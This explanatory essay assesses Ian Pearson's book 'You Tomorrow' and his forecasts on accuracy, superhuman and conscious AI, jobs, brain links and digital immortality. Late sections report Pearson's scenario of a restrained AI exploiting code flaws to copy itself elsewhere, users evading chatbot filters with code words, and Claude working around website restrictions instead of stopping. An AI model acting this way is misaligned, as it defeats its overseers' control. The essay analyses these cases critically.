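# Ian Pearson's "You Tomorrow" and its forecasts about AI, the body and the mind

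## The book, its author and his claim to accuracy

*You Tomorrow* is a popular book by the British futurologist Ian Pearson about how technology may change ordinary life, from genetic design before birth to possible immortality. Futurologists, also called futurists, try to say what the future will probably hold, mainly by extrapolation. They take a measured trend, such as the falling price of computing, and assume it will continue at a known rate. Pearson has done this for a living since 1991, and he claims to be right about 85% of the time when forecasting 10 to 15 years ahead. How far to trust the book depends a good deal on whether that figure is meaningful.

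### Pearson's career

Pearson graduated in applied mathematics and theoretical physics from Queen's University Belfast in 1981, then spent four years at Shorts Missile Systems, according to *Ian Pearson*, his profile at the booking agency Speakers Den. He joined BT Laboratories, the research arm of the British telephone company, as a performance analyst and later worked on network design, cybernetics and mobile systems. His futures work grew out of network planning. In 1991 he found he could write about the future all day without his boss sending him back to engineering. A couple of years later, journalists started calling him a futurologist, and he kept the title. He left BT in 2007 and set up Futurizon, a small firm through which he consults and lectures. His doctorate is honorary, from the University of Westminster, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page.

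Much of the readily available information about Pearson comes from speaker biographies written to promote him, so it warrants caution. These biographies credit him with inventing text messaging and with well over a thousand other inventions.

### The book and its readers

KurzweilAI, a website founded by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, listed a Kindle edition of *You Tomorrow*, about 85,000 words long, on 24 December 2012. It is unclear who published the editions of 2013 and later, or what Pearson changed in them. His *Total Sustainability* came out in October 2013 as a paperback through CreateSpace, a self-publishing service, but he may have published *You Tomorrow* differently. Lists of his work don't help either, since the Lifeboat Foundation names several of his books but not *You Tomorrow*, and *Pearson, Ian*, the World Academy of Art and Science's entry on him as a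 fellow, gives a total of eight books without titles.

The book's five parts cover the stages of life and the future of humanity, everyday lifestyle, careers, belongings, and surroundings. Going by the book's description, the first part is the most relevant to human enhancement because it includes genetic design, immortality and the question of a digital identity that outlasts the body. AI is most directly relevant to careers. The parts on lifestyle, belongings and surroundings are about the technology people would live with every day.

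The book seems to have drawn almost no published response. No independent reviews, reader ratings or scholarly citations have come to light. Pearson himself is a regular in the British media, with well over 850 television and radio appearances according to the World Academy of Art and Science. Those appearances are evidence that he is in demand as a commentator, but not that anyone found the book persuasive.

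### How he forecasts

Pearson began forecasting with computer models, which he had built for a decade as an engineer, but soon decided they were of limited use because nobody knows all the variables or the equations. *Interview of BT Futurologist Ian Pearson* (Nova, 2006) reproduced his account of what he did instead. When he learns that somebody is researching a particular technology, he combines it with other current research and asks what companies could build from the combination in a decade or so. He and his colleagues then discuss how people might use the products, and discard the possibilities that people probably won't want. The only filters he named for that last step were common sense and some business intuition.

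His example of an idea to throw out was a "whacky" scheme to network everything in the home so that somebody at the office could close the curtains. He thought it would probably flop. Motorised curtains controlled by phone are now an ordinary purchase, though Pearson can fairly reply that few people have networked *every* object they own. Still, the example shows that one part of his method is weaker than the other. His forecasts depend both on knowing what laboratories are working on, which is real evidence about what engineers will be able to build, and on guessing what the public will want, which is much closer to opinion.

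In a *Profile* published by the travel trade magazine Travolution while he was still at BT, Pearson compared forecasting to driving through fog: the driver may misread a shape in the distance, but nobody sensible stops looking out of the window. This is a reasonable defence of forecasting as rough guidance, but it fits poorly with a precise success rate. In the same profile he said that the future is "never predictable" and that he hoped to be retired before anyone proved him wrong.

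The method's most checkable product is BT's technology timeline, a list of hundreds of developments, each described in one line and given a window of years. Neild and Pearson (2005) opened the *2005 BT Technology Timeline* with a caveat about its entries: "We are just saying they are possible". If taken literally, the list cannot be scored, because something possible may never happen. An accuracy rate makes sense only if each entry is a claim that the development will exist by the date given.

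### Where the 85% comes from

Pearson has told an interviewer that 85 to 90% accuracy is "certainly achievable" over ten years. BT had been making a similar claim for some time. *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold* (2005) put the accuracy of the first timeline, from the early 1990s, at 80 to 90%. BT may have kept an honest tally, but no scored list behind either figure has surfaced. Without one, outsiders can't check the figures or tell which forecasts were counted, who judged them, or how the judge scored forecasts that were vague or came true late.

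The 2005 timeline shows why those missing rules matter, since a percentage gives equal weight to very different entries. The world population reached 7 billion in 2011, within the forecast range of 2008–2012, but demographers had long expected it. "Emotional objects, switches etc around home", forecast for 2006–2010, could be a hit or a miss depending on what an emotional switch is. "Androids form 10% of population", forecast for 2016–2020, was a miss.

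Wording also affects whether a forecast can be proved wrong. In *Technology Timeline* (2000), a journal paper on life in 2020, Pearson wrote that it was possible that some of our friends would be synthetic and that we would not necessarily know which. It is hard to see what could have refuted that. By 2005 he had turned the same idea into an entry with a window of 2008–2012 and dropped the word "possible", so it could at least be proved wrong.

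Forecast dates also move from one list to the next. In January 1995 Pearson and his BT colleague Peter Cochrane published 200 forecasts in a trade journal, including one that virtual reality would be used in living areas by 1999. Ten years later Neild and Pearson listed virtual reality scenes in living areas for 2011–2015. A scorer who checks only the latest edition of a rolling list will not count the earlier miss.

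The closest thing to an outside check is *Back to the Future* (2025), a blog post about the 1995 list by the telecoms software company Cerillion. Cerillion found that many of the broad social forecasts had come true, including electronic shopping as the norm, widespread distance learning and electronic addiction as a big problem. Nine dated technology forecasts that it examined closely did much worse. Supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations a second in 2001, three years ahead of the forecast. Shared virtual spaces arrived before their 2005 date if the online world *Second Life* counts. The other seven technologies came late, took a different form, or have still not properly arrived.

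Four of those nine fall inside the range for which Pearson claims 85%, with dates 10 to 15 years after January 1995:

| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language information retrieval at home | 2005 | Wide adoption began with Apple's Siri in 2011 |
| Many scattered people sharing a virtual space | 2005 | *Second Life* in 2003, on a broad reading; virtual-reality versions much later |
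| Telephone-quality speech at 2–4 kbit/s | 2008 | Military and research systems managed intelligible speech at that rate, but far below telephone quality; commercial networks still favour higher rates |
| One personal number for every device | 2009 | Still not in general use |

Only one of the four forecasts was a hit, and counting it as one is generous. A blogger chose these four out of 200, so they can't establish an accuracy rate, and missing Siri's arrival by six years is rather good for a forecast made in 1995. But then the claim should be that Pearson often sees what is coming and is less reliable about when, not that he is 85% accurate at a stated time horizon.

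Failed forecasts are also easy to find. Travolution reported his view that by 2015 machines more intelligent than people would do both manual and desk work, leaving humans with jobs such as hairdressing and physiotherapy. Champions Speakers Agency's *Ian Pearson* page, which promotes him as a speaker, cites his 2017 forecast that smartphones would be obsolete by 2025. But hand-picked examples prove little, whether they are failures or successes. It is more useful to ask how much a score of 85% would mean if it were true.

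### Seventeen out of twenty

Suppose two forecasters each publish 20 forecasts, and 17 of each set (85%) come true. One is bold and picks questions on which well-informed people are evenly split. Guessing would produce about 10 hits, and the chance of getting 17 or more by luck is about 1 in 776 if the questions are independent. The other is cautious and picks 18 developments that informed people already think are 90% likely and two that they think are 40% likely. Someone with no insight who made those picks should still expect 18 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 17 hits.

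A standard way to separate the two is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose both forecasters claimed 85% confidence in every forecast, and the cautious one got 16 of the safe items and one of the long shots right.

| | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
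|---|---|---|
| Hits | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Score from using informed opinion instead | 0.250 | 0.115 |

The bold forecaster roughly halves the error of informed opinion. The cautious one does slightly worse than informed opinion, with the same 85%.

Vague forecasts can also inflate the accuracy figure. Suppose that, of 20 forecasts, 12 clearly came true, three clearly failed and five are too vague to judge. The success rate is 60% if the vague ones count as failures, 80% if they are excluded, and 85% if they count as successes.

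### What happens when someone else keeps score

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, ran this kind of test on Kurzweil, whose methods resemble Pearson's. They broke the forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. A statement counted as correct if it was true by 2011. Of 531 judgements, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers could not classify the remaining 11%. Counting both "true" and "weakly true" gives a success rate of 42%, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive for such specific forecasts. Counting only "true" would lower the rate to 27%, while leaving out the unclassifiable answers would raise it to 48%. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102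 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

The programmer and blogger Dan Luu later scored a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions at 7%. An admirer had cited the same list for an 86% success rate. Luu and the volunteers scored different lists, so their results don't strictly conflict, but the range from 7% to 86% shows how much Kurzweil's score depends on who is marking. Luu also found that the economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect record, mostly because he made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets. Caplan is a real example of the cautious forecaster, though he was open about his approach.

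Futurists who grade their own forecasts report similarly high accuracy. In Hinesight's *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines rated 66% of his own group's forecasts correct and another 22% "essentially correct", for a total of 88%, close to Kurzweil's 86% and Pearson's 85%. Outside scorers give much lower figures. Besides the figures for Kurzweil, Luu gave the futurist Patrick Dixon 10% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and Clearer Thinking found that about 16% of 43 dated predictions by Elon Musk came true on time. Pearson's figure is typical of a self-assessment, but it would be exceptional if an independent judge confirmed it on forecasts of any difficulty.

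Pearson's accuracy could be tested properly. Bryce Space and Technology set out to verify at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and to find out whether the method, subject or time frame affected the odds of success. Pearson's timelines would suit such a study because they are old, long and full of dates. But they give no probabilities, even for forecasts as different as a population milestone and a population of androids, so nobody could check his calibration, meaning whether he is right more often when he is more confident.

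There is a further reason to discount a general track record when judging forecasts about AI. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress that needs "grind", which comes from steady effort on a fairly predictable schedule, from progress that needs "insight", which depends on someone having a new idea. Their main example of grind is the growth of computing power, which is also where the 1995 list did best. People dispute whether a thinking or conscious machine needs only more grind. Experts also tend to judge well when they get quick feedback, but someone who names a date for human-level AI may wait decades for any. Armstrong and colleagues drew on a collection of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave dates. Leaving aside dates beyond 2100, the experts' estimates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, and more than a third of all the predictions put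 the event 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Machines have since done much that Armstrong and colleagues treated as out of reach, but that doesn't show that the forecasters had skill, because their dates were so scattered that some were bound to be close.

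## Machines that outthink people and become conscious

Over two decades, Pearson gave 2015, 2020 and 2025 as dates for superhuman AI, meaning a machine that does better than people at most mental tasks. He usually expected a conscious machine, one with experiences of its own, at about the same time. But a machine could be superhuman without being conscious. As of late 2026, there is almost no evidence about whether machines experience anything, although there is plenty about what they can do.

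### From 2015 to 2025

In *Future Branches on the Human Tree*, written in the mid-1990s, Pearson expected computers to become more intelligent than people around 2015. He called the new intelligence *Robotus primus* and stressed that it was a mind, not a robot. It would be spread over many machines and use androids, or humanlike robots, as tools. He also expected each elite model to be replaced quickly by its successors, which fairly describes how AI companies now release their products.

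The best-known forecast comes from Smith's *2050* (2005), an interview in the British newspaper *The Observer*, in which Pearson said it was "possible to make a conscious computer with superhuman levels of intelligence before 2020". Three months later, Neild and Pearson's technology timeline put robots "physically and mentally superior to humans" in the 2030s. But its list of wild cards, surprises that could come at almost any time, gave 2015 for self-aware machine intelligence. The three dates, of which the interview gave only 2020, are consistent if 2015 was the earliest conceivable, 2020 was feasible and the 2030s were likely, especially since a superior robot also needs a good body.

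*BT Futurologist On Smart Yogurt and the $7 PC* (WelshBint, 2006) summarised an interview with Pearson for readers of the technology site Slashdot. He once again expected the first computers as smart as people by 2015, and estimated that 30–40% of AI researchers shared his belief that such machines were achievable.

Pearson (2009) made his fullest argument three years later in *Wisdom received, over and out*, an essay for *Times Higher Education*. He wrote that researchers could already monitor brain signals at millimetre resolution, and that nanowires could pick up signals from different parts of a single cell. He expected that this work would reveal how the brain produces consciousness and that computer designers would copy the mechanism. Because progress in one field speeds up progress in others, he thought conscious machines were possible "as early as 2020". They would surpass the human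 level because every machine could draw immediately on what the others had learned, and so gain many lifetimes of experience in a few minutes.

Brains are physical objects that think, and no known law of nature limits thinking to brains. This is a sound starting point, but it supports only the claim that a thinking machine is possible. The forecast date rests on accelerating progress, and nobody can work out a date from the speed of progress without also knowing how much work remains. In 2009 nobody knew how much brain science a conscious machine would require, or whether it would require any.

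When *You Tomorrow* appeared in December 2012, Pearson's most recent forecast date was 2020. He probably had a similar date in mind when he wrote the book, but this is an inference from the essay, not a forecast made in the book. In 2016 he told Business Insider that computers could become conscious by 2025, perhaps by 2020, and named Google's DeepMind as the laboratory that might achieve this.

In the mid-1990s, Pearson expected human-level AI in twenty years, and by 2016 he expected it in less than ten. His predicted date slipped by about ten years over those two decades, so his forecasts don't quite fit the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

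### The PlayStation calculation

Pearson told *The Observer* that Sony's newly announced PlayStation 3 had 1% of the power of a human brain. It was also 35 times as powerful as the console it replaced, so he concluded that the PlayStation 5 would probably match a brain.

If each generation is 35 times stronger than the last, the PlayStation 4 has 0.01 × 35 = 0.35 of a brain and the PlayStation 5 has 0.35 × 35 = 12.25 brains. Pearson's forecast was more cautious than this extrapolation, because growing from 1% to 100% of a brain in two generations takes only a tenfold gain each time.

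Sony rates its consoles in floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with decimal places. Its headline figures give a very different result:

| Console | Brains, if each generation is 35 times stronger | Sony's figure (trillion operations a second) | Brains, using Sony's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 (2006) | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
| PlayStation 4 (2013) | 0.35 | 1.84 | 0.009 |
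| PlayStation 5 (2020) | 12.25 | 10.28 | 0.05 |

The PlayStation 4 looks weaker than its predecessor because Sony's 2005 figure for the PlayStation 3 counted fixed-purpose graphics circuits that the later figures leave out. The PlayStation 3's main processor alone managed about 0.218 trillion operations a second, 35 times the figure for the PlayStation 2's processor, which is probably where Pearson got his 35. On that narrower count, the PlayStation 5 is 47 times as powerful as the PlayStation 3 and has nearly half the processing power of a human brain. The forecast was therefore out by a factor of between two and twenty, which is reasonable for a fifteen-year extrapolation, although growth did not continue at a steady 35-fold rate.

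The 1% figure is less certain. If 2 trillion operations a second are 1% of a brain, a whole brain performs 200 trillion. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a much lower estimate in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995). He compared the retina with computer-vision programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to do the retina's job. He multiplied this by ten thousand to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. By Moravec's estimate, the PlayStation 5 matches a human brain and Pearson's forecast came true in 2020, but nobody thinks the console is intelligent.

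Operations per second measure only how fast a machine calculates. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, does the same number of calculations for each word before training as after, but before training it produces gibberish. Computing power still matters a great deal, because training takes enormous amounts of it, but predicting when hardware will be fast enough does not establish when the software will be ready. David Stein, a reader who commented on WelshBint's post in 2006, made much the same objection. He accepted that computers would keep getting faster but argued that the field was short of ideas about creativity, emotion and memory, so nobody could say when AI would arrive.

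Even the forecasts about hardware alone were too early. Neild and Pearson expected supercomputers to pass a billion billion operations a second in 2011–2015, but the first confirmed case came in 2022. They expected desktop computers to match the brain's speed by 2013–2017. Moravec's *After Life*, written in the late 1980s, predicted that personal computers would do so within about forty years, or by roughly 2030.

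The 2005 timeline also forecasts "smart yoghurt" for the 2020s, a colony with a human IQ made of bacteria with electronics inside them, but nobody is close to making it. Soft Machines' *Intelligent yoghurt by 2025*, a blog post from 2005, pointed out that the wet interior of a bacterium would be a difficult place for molecular electronics. The blogger also thought that Pearson had let his taste for catchy headlines override his judgement.

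### Michaelson's objection

A week after the 2009 essay, the computer scientist Greg Michaelson replied in a letter, *Tongue-tied 2* (2009). He pointed out that Arthur C. Clarke had predicted in 1962 that AI would arrive by the mid-1990s, and that it was still far off. He thought the central problem was giving machines "real-world semantics", a grasp of what words mean that would let them build rich models of reality, as people do. He was baffled that governments did not give research on meaning the same priority as the Human Genome Project, and that universities were cutting linguistics.

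Language models have resolved much of this. Developers train them to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, then reward them for good answers. The developers did not first work out a theory of meaning, which Michaelson thought necessary, or reverse-engineer the brain, as Pearson expected. The resulting systems translate, follow complicated instructions and carry out long tasks on a computer. It is hard to see how they could do so without some working model of what the words are about.

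That model still has gaps. Language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, including citations of works that don't exist. They also learn mostly from text and pictures, not from handling objects, which gives some support to Michaelson's emphasis on the real world.

The objection also has a philosophical version, which a machine can't refute by giving good answers. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to match incoming Chinese symbols with suitable replies. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. His critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the understanding may belong to the whole system, just as no single neuron understands English. The two sides disagree about whether there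 is more to understanding than using words correctly in every situation. Pearson's forecast that machines will outthink people doesn't depend on the answer, but his forecast that they will become conscious might.

### How able machines are in late 2026

AI has now matched or beaten some of the best people at very difficult intellectual work. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. In July 2025 AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems.

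Ordinary professional work is a better test of Pearson's claim, because superhuman AI has to do well across most tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. So in the last of the three years Pearson named, agents fell far short of professionals on this kind of work. They have improved a great deal since.

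Superhuman AI in Pearson's sense had not arrived by 2015, 2020 or 2025, and it still hasn't if a machine has to match professionals on most of what they do. But the Slashdot readers who laughed at him in 2006 did not predict much better. One commenter on WelshBint's post wrote that in more than forty years of AI research nobody had shown even the foundations of real AI, though researchers had already been working for decades on neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's models.

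Some of the timeline's milestones are poor tests of ability. Neild and Pearson expected an AI to gain a PhD and win a Nobel Prize in the 2020s. Machines now produce mathematics well above doctoral standard, but universities and prize committees give degrees and prizes to people. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to the developers of an AI that predicts protein structures.

### The value of brain power

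Because Pearson expected machines to outthink people, he also expected them to take over people's work. Industrial machines had reduced the value of muscle power, and in *Future Branches on the Human Tree* he argued that computers would do the same to brain power, until its value reached zero. Machines would run and staff whole corporations, and companies that still used people would fail. Output could still grow, so everyone might live well without working. He also thought that people might panic as they lost control, and that wars might follow. He expected ideas of wealth and ownership to be severely challenged but did not explain who would own the machines, which would largely determine how well people without jobs lived.

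Pearson and Neild forecast that companies without humans would appear in 2008–2012. In 2013–2017, people would start to notice AI as a cause of redundancy, and machines would write most software. Travolution reported Pearson's argument that desk workers would be redundant because machines would do their jobs "for free".

If a machine does a job as well as a person, nobody will pay the person much more than the machine costs. Machines already do some expert work for very little. Google Translate, for example, translates ordinary documents for free, and a translator can't make a living by matching that price.

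However, few jobs consist of a single well-defined task. Much of what employers pay for is open-ended work, such as deciding what to ask and noticing when an answer is useless. Human brain power keeps its value in that work for as long as people do it better than machines.

The wider evidence on jobs is mixed. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, about a decade after Pearson expected it to write most software in general, but no major company does without human staff. People now see AI as a threat to their work. When Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, they demanded limits on the studios' use of AI, and the settlement included some. Writers who can win terms by stopping work are still worth paying, so the value of their brain power is far from zero. But disputes like theirs would also be likely in the early stages of what Pearson forecasts.

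### Whether any machine is conscious

In *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2015) asked whether a machine with human-level intelligence would have to be conscious. He thought the question important because a yes would raise others, such as whether the machine could suffer and whether it deserved rights. Pearson's forecasts mostly don't distinguish intelligence from consciousness, but his theory of consciousness does.

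In 2005 he called consciousness "just another sense", and AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005) reported why he wanted computers to have it. A conscious computer could have emotions, and he wanted the one flying his aeroplane to be more terrified of crashing than he was. (An autopilot that gives enough weight to avoiding a crash would do the job without the terror.)

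Pearson (2018) explained the idea of a sense more fully. In the brain, large groups of neurons feed their signals back to themselves. This loop works as a short-term memory, which gives the group time to sense its own sensing while it is still happening. He thought this could explain consciousness. The neural networks of the day passed signals only forward, and engineers trained them by back-propagation, which works backwards from each error to adjust the network's connections. He believed that these networks, like any digital neural network, could become extremely intelligent but never conscious. If researchers turned to feedback, he thought conscious machines could follow "in no time", though they would probably need analogue hardware.

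If Pearson's theory is right, his forecasts of a conscious machine by 2020 or 2025 have failed, because today's leading models are digital networks trained by back-propagation. A language model feeds each word it produces back into itself, which is a kind of feedback, but it is still digital. Feedback may explain how a system keeps track of its own activity, but Pearson still needs to explain why keeping track should feel like anything. A video camera pointed at its own screen has a feedback loop, and few people think it has experiences. Pearson admitted that he might be "talking nonsense".

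AI companies disagree about this too. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He has since added that protecting their welfare is "very dangerous", because models trained to think it matters will be very hard to control. That may be a good reason not to train them that way, but it isn't evidence about whether they feel anything.

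No agreed test can settle the dispute. Asking the model doesn't help, because it has learned from human writing about feelings and would produce similar writing whether or not it had any. A denial is no better as evidence, since developers also train models in how to describe themselves. Looking inside the model helps only if researchers know what to look for, and theories of consciousness disagree about that. Pearson would look for analogue feedback, while someone who thinks consciousness depends on how a system handles information would not care what the system is made of. We judge other people to be conscious because they have brains and bodies like ours as well as behaving like us, but a machine can resemble us only in behaviour. One computer scientist surveyed by Emerj, a firm that researches the AI market, thought that evidence could in principle resolve the question but had not done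 so yet.

### "The beginning of the end"

Pearson told Business Insider in 2016 that a superhuman, conscious computer at DeepMind "could be the beginning of the end, really". He gave no argument for this claim there, but he had given one in his 2015 blog post *Benign AI*.

Pearson argued that software that isn't conscious has no will of its own, so its makers can easily keep it within limits, and the danger comes from people who misuse it. Filters will not stop them all, because a criminal can describe a plan in code words. Chatbot users have since got round filters this way. But a conscious machine might develop wants of its own. If its makers restrained it, it might recognise the restraints, look for flaws in the code and build an unrestrained copy of itself somewhere else. If it could also design its successors, they would soon be far smarter than the people trying to contain them.

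A machine that outthinks people could kill them without hating them. In *Nano Tech Inside Human Brain Can Make it Billion Times Smarter* (2018), an interview with the Russian state broadcaster Sputnik International, Pearson imagined one running an advanced physics experiment that happens to kill everybody. It goes ahead because it considers people too insignificant for their deaths to matter much.

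Pearson does argue for the danger, but he concludes only that there is no reason to assume a superhuman machine will or won't turn on people. Some of his support is thin, since he relies on a comparison with bringing up children and on the plots of the video games *Mass Effect* and *Halo*.

Pearson's argument is weakest where it ties danger to consciousness. A machine can pursue a goal and get around obstacles whether or not it feels anything. Anthropic reported a mild case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and people could see what had gone wrong without deciding whether Claude was conscious. Pearson's warning therefore also applies to machines that aren't conscious,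 and his reassurance about them doesn't hold.

His remedy has become stricter. In 2005, in BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download*, he called for "a complete global debate" about building machines as smart as people. By 2015 he wanted nobody to build a superhuman AI until after 2050, once people could keep up through a direct brain link, and in 2018 he repeated to Kharpal, a CNBC reporter, that building one sooner would be unsafe. But in Emerj's *Emerging Tech “Hype Bubbles” vs Real Influence* he argued that a smarter-than-human AI may be much easier to create than an enhanced human brain, and in 2009 he had warned that the military advantage might override any regulation. If he is right about both, superhuman AI will probably arrive before enhanced human brains.

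## Enhanced bodies, merged minds and the ownership of a digital self

According to its description, *You Tomorrow* covers genetic design, immortality and a virtual world laid over the real one. The virtual layer is the closest of the three to everyday use. In September 2025 Meta began selling glasses that show text and pictures over the wearer's view, with a wristband that controls them by detecting electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. Genetic design and immortality are much further off. In his other writing, Pearson describes them as parts of one long process in which people improve their bodies, connect their brains to computers and eventually stop needing bodies.

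### From *Homo optimus* to *Homo machinus*

Pearson described the whole process in *Future Branches on the Human Tree*. It is unclear where this essay first appeared, but it mentions what chips could do "even in 1995", so he probably wrote it that year or soon after. He named each stage as if it were a new species:

| Name | What it is | Why it appears, or why it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo optimus* | People with improved biology | Falls behind because a link to a smarter machine adds more than better genes do |
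| *Homo cyberneticus* | Ordinary people with a direct brain link | Machines are already smarter than people, so whoever links to them gains a great advantage |
| *Homo hybridus* | People with both improvements | People who accept one will probably accept the other, and their bodies are better than those of *Homo cyberneticus* |
| *Homo machinus* | Minds with no biological body | Most of the mind already runs on machines, so the body becomes redundant |

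Pearson expected a machine mind, *Robotus primus*, around 2015. He thought it would live alongside them and might soon merge with *Homo machinus*. He also imagined sending bodiless minds to other stars in tiny shells, with microscopic machines that would build them new bodies on arrival.

The names exaggerate the biological change, because a brain link isn't inherited and the children of *Homo cyberneticus* would be ordinary babies. The sequence makes more sense as a forecast about competition. Pearson compared people who refuse the link, whom he called *Homo ludditus*, with people in the 1990s who refused to use computers and shut themselves out of the workplace. If the link gives a big enough advantage, many people will feel they have to accept it even if they dislike the idea.

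Pearson has since made the same argument about humanity as a whole. In 2018 he told a conference panel in Dubai that AI could become billions of times smarter than people, and Kharpal reported his view that people may need to merge with computers to survive. The NZ Herald also reported his condition that, once people are linked to the machines, the machines "don't get way ahead" of them.

But a brain link is only worthwhile if it works better than using the same machine through a screen. More than a billion people now use AI by typing or talking to it. An implant might save them some time, but their own brains would still have to understand the answers. The speaker in Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM February 13 2026 Transcript* (2026) was similarly pessimistic about augmenting people's inner thoughts, and said that replacing those thoughts with something quite different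 would leave the person much less involved. People would have to watch the computation from outside, as they watch nature.

By 2016 Pearson had simplified the scheme. *Homo optimus* had originally meant people with better biology and no computer link, but Griffiths (2016), in *Expert believes super humans called Homo optimus will talk to machines*, reported for the *Daily Mail* that it would be a blend of human and computer and could arrive by 2050. APAN's *Is technology causing us to 'evolve' into a new SPECIES?*, a fuller copy of the article, includes Pearson's suggestion that most space travellers will resemble fairies, because small people are cheaper to transport and wings would be useful in zero gravity.

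### Better genes and longer lives

The genetic part of the forecast has barely begun to come true. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later jailed him for three years. At least two American companies announced plans in 2025 to research embryo editing, while professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on using it to make babies. Doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made for him alone, but they designed it to correct his liver cells, not to change genes he could pass on.

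Parents can already pay to have embryos ranked by their genetic risk of disease, and some companies also predict intelligence. Parents can choose only among the embryos they produce, so this is selection rather than design. Designing a cleverer child would be much harder than correcting a single faulty gene, because thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all very slightly, and many also affect other traits.

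Pearson expects machines to deliver immortality before biology does. In a February 2018 interview with *The Sun*, republished by Fox News, he described three routes to it: renewing the body, using android bodies, and living in a virtual world. He thought people would be linking their minds to machines "a long time before" they could rejuvenate their bodies whenever they liked.

Pearson was probably right that rejuvenation would be slow. No trial has shown that a treatment extends human life by slowing ageing, and nobody has beaten the record of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122. In January 2026 the American drug regulator cleared Life Biosciences to start the first human trial of partial reprogramming, a technique for returning cells to a younger state. The trial is for people with diseases of the optic nerve. The philosopher and gerontologist Tallis pointed out in *Technoimmortalization*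 that even completely successful rejuvenation would not make people immortal, because they would still die of accidents and new diseases.

### Direct brain links

Researchers have made more progress with brain links, although mostly in sending signals from the brain to a computer. Peter Cochrane, who ran BT's laboratories, forecast that scientists would start developing ways to connect chips to the brain by 2020 (Connor, 1995, *The ultimate PC*). This was too cautious, since a paralysed man was already moving a cursor through a brain implant in 2004. Cochrane also expected such a link to let people carry a whole encyclopedia in their heads, which nobody can do yet.

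IFLScience's *Are Humans Really On The Brink Of Achieving Immortality?* (2018) described the state of the technology at the time of Pearson's *Sun* interview. Implants let some people with paralysis or amputations control computers or robotic limbs, while devices mounted outside the head let completely paralysed patients answer yes-or-no questions. The technology could read only signals that came from one part of the brain, such as the area that controls movement, or that were completely unambiguous. According to the article, Pearson's predictions "may be reasonable" given the field's progress over the previous 20 years. The technology has since advanced quickly. In 2024 researchers in California reported an implant that turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. A year later, a Stanford team decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to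 74% accuracy.

Sending information into the brain is harder. Cochlear implants have given hearing to many deaf people, and electrodes in the brain can produce a feeling of touch, but neither puts thoughts into the brain. In the 1990s Pearson admitted that nobody had shown how to do that, and said only that it did "not seem unreasonable" to assume it was possible, perhaps with electric fields and no physical contact. His whole sequence depends on that assumption, which is still unproven.

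A full link to the brain would also need far more electrodes than today's implants have. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had enrolled 21 people in its trials by January 2026. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes and the brain has about 86 billion neurons, or one electrode for every 84 million neurons. If a full link needs one electrode for every thousand neurons, it would take 86 million electrodes, a little over 16 doublings from today's implant. The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, 16 doublings would take until about 2140. To reach 86 million electrodes by 2050, engineers would need to double the number every 18 months.

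One electrode per thousand neurons is only an illustration, and a useful link might need far fewer. AI could also speed up the research, as Pearson has always expected. But he usually forecasts by extrapolating from a trend, and this trend doesn't support a date of 2050.

### The year 2050

Pearson has changed his account of how people will outlive their bodies more often than he has changed the date:

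| When he made the forecast | How the mind survives | First available | Available to most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | A backup copy in a computer | Perhaps a few years after 2015 | No separate date |
| 2005 | A download into a computer | 2050 | 2075 or 2080 |
| 2016 | A full brain link, then a move into an android | 2050 | 2070 |
| February 2018 | A mind in the cloud that uses androids | 2045–2050 | 2060s, or 2070 in poor countries |
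| July 2018 | A mind that grows into outside computers | About 2050 | 2060 or later |

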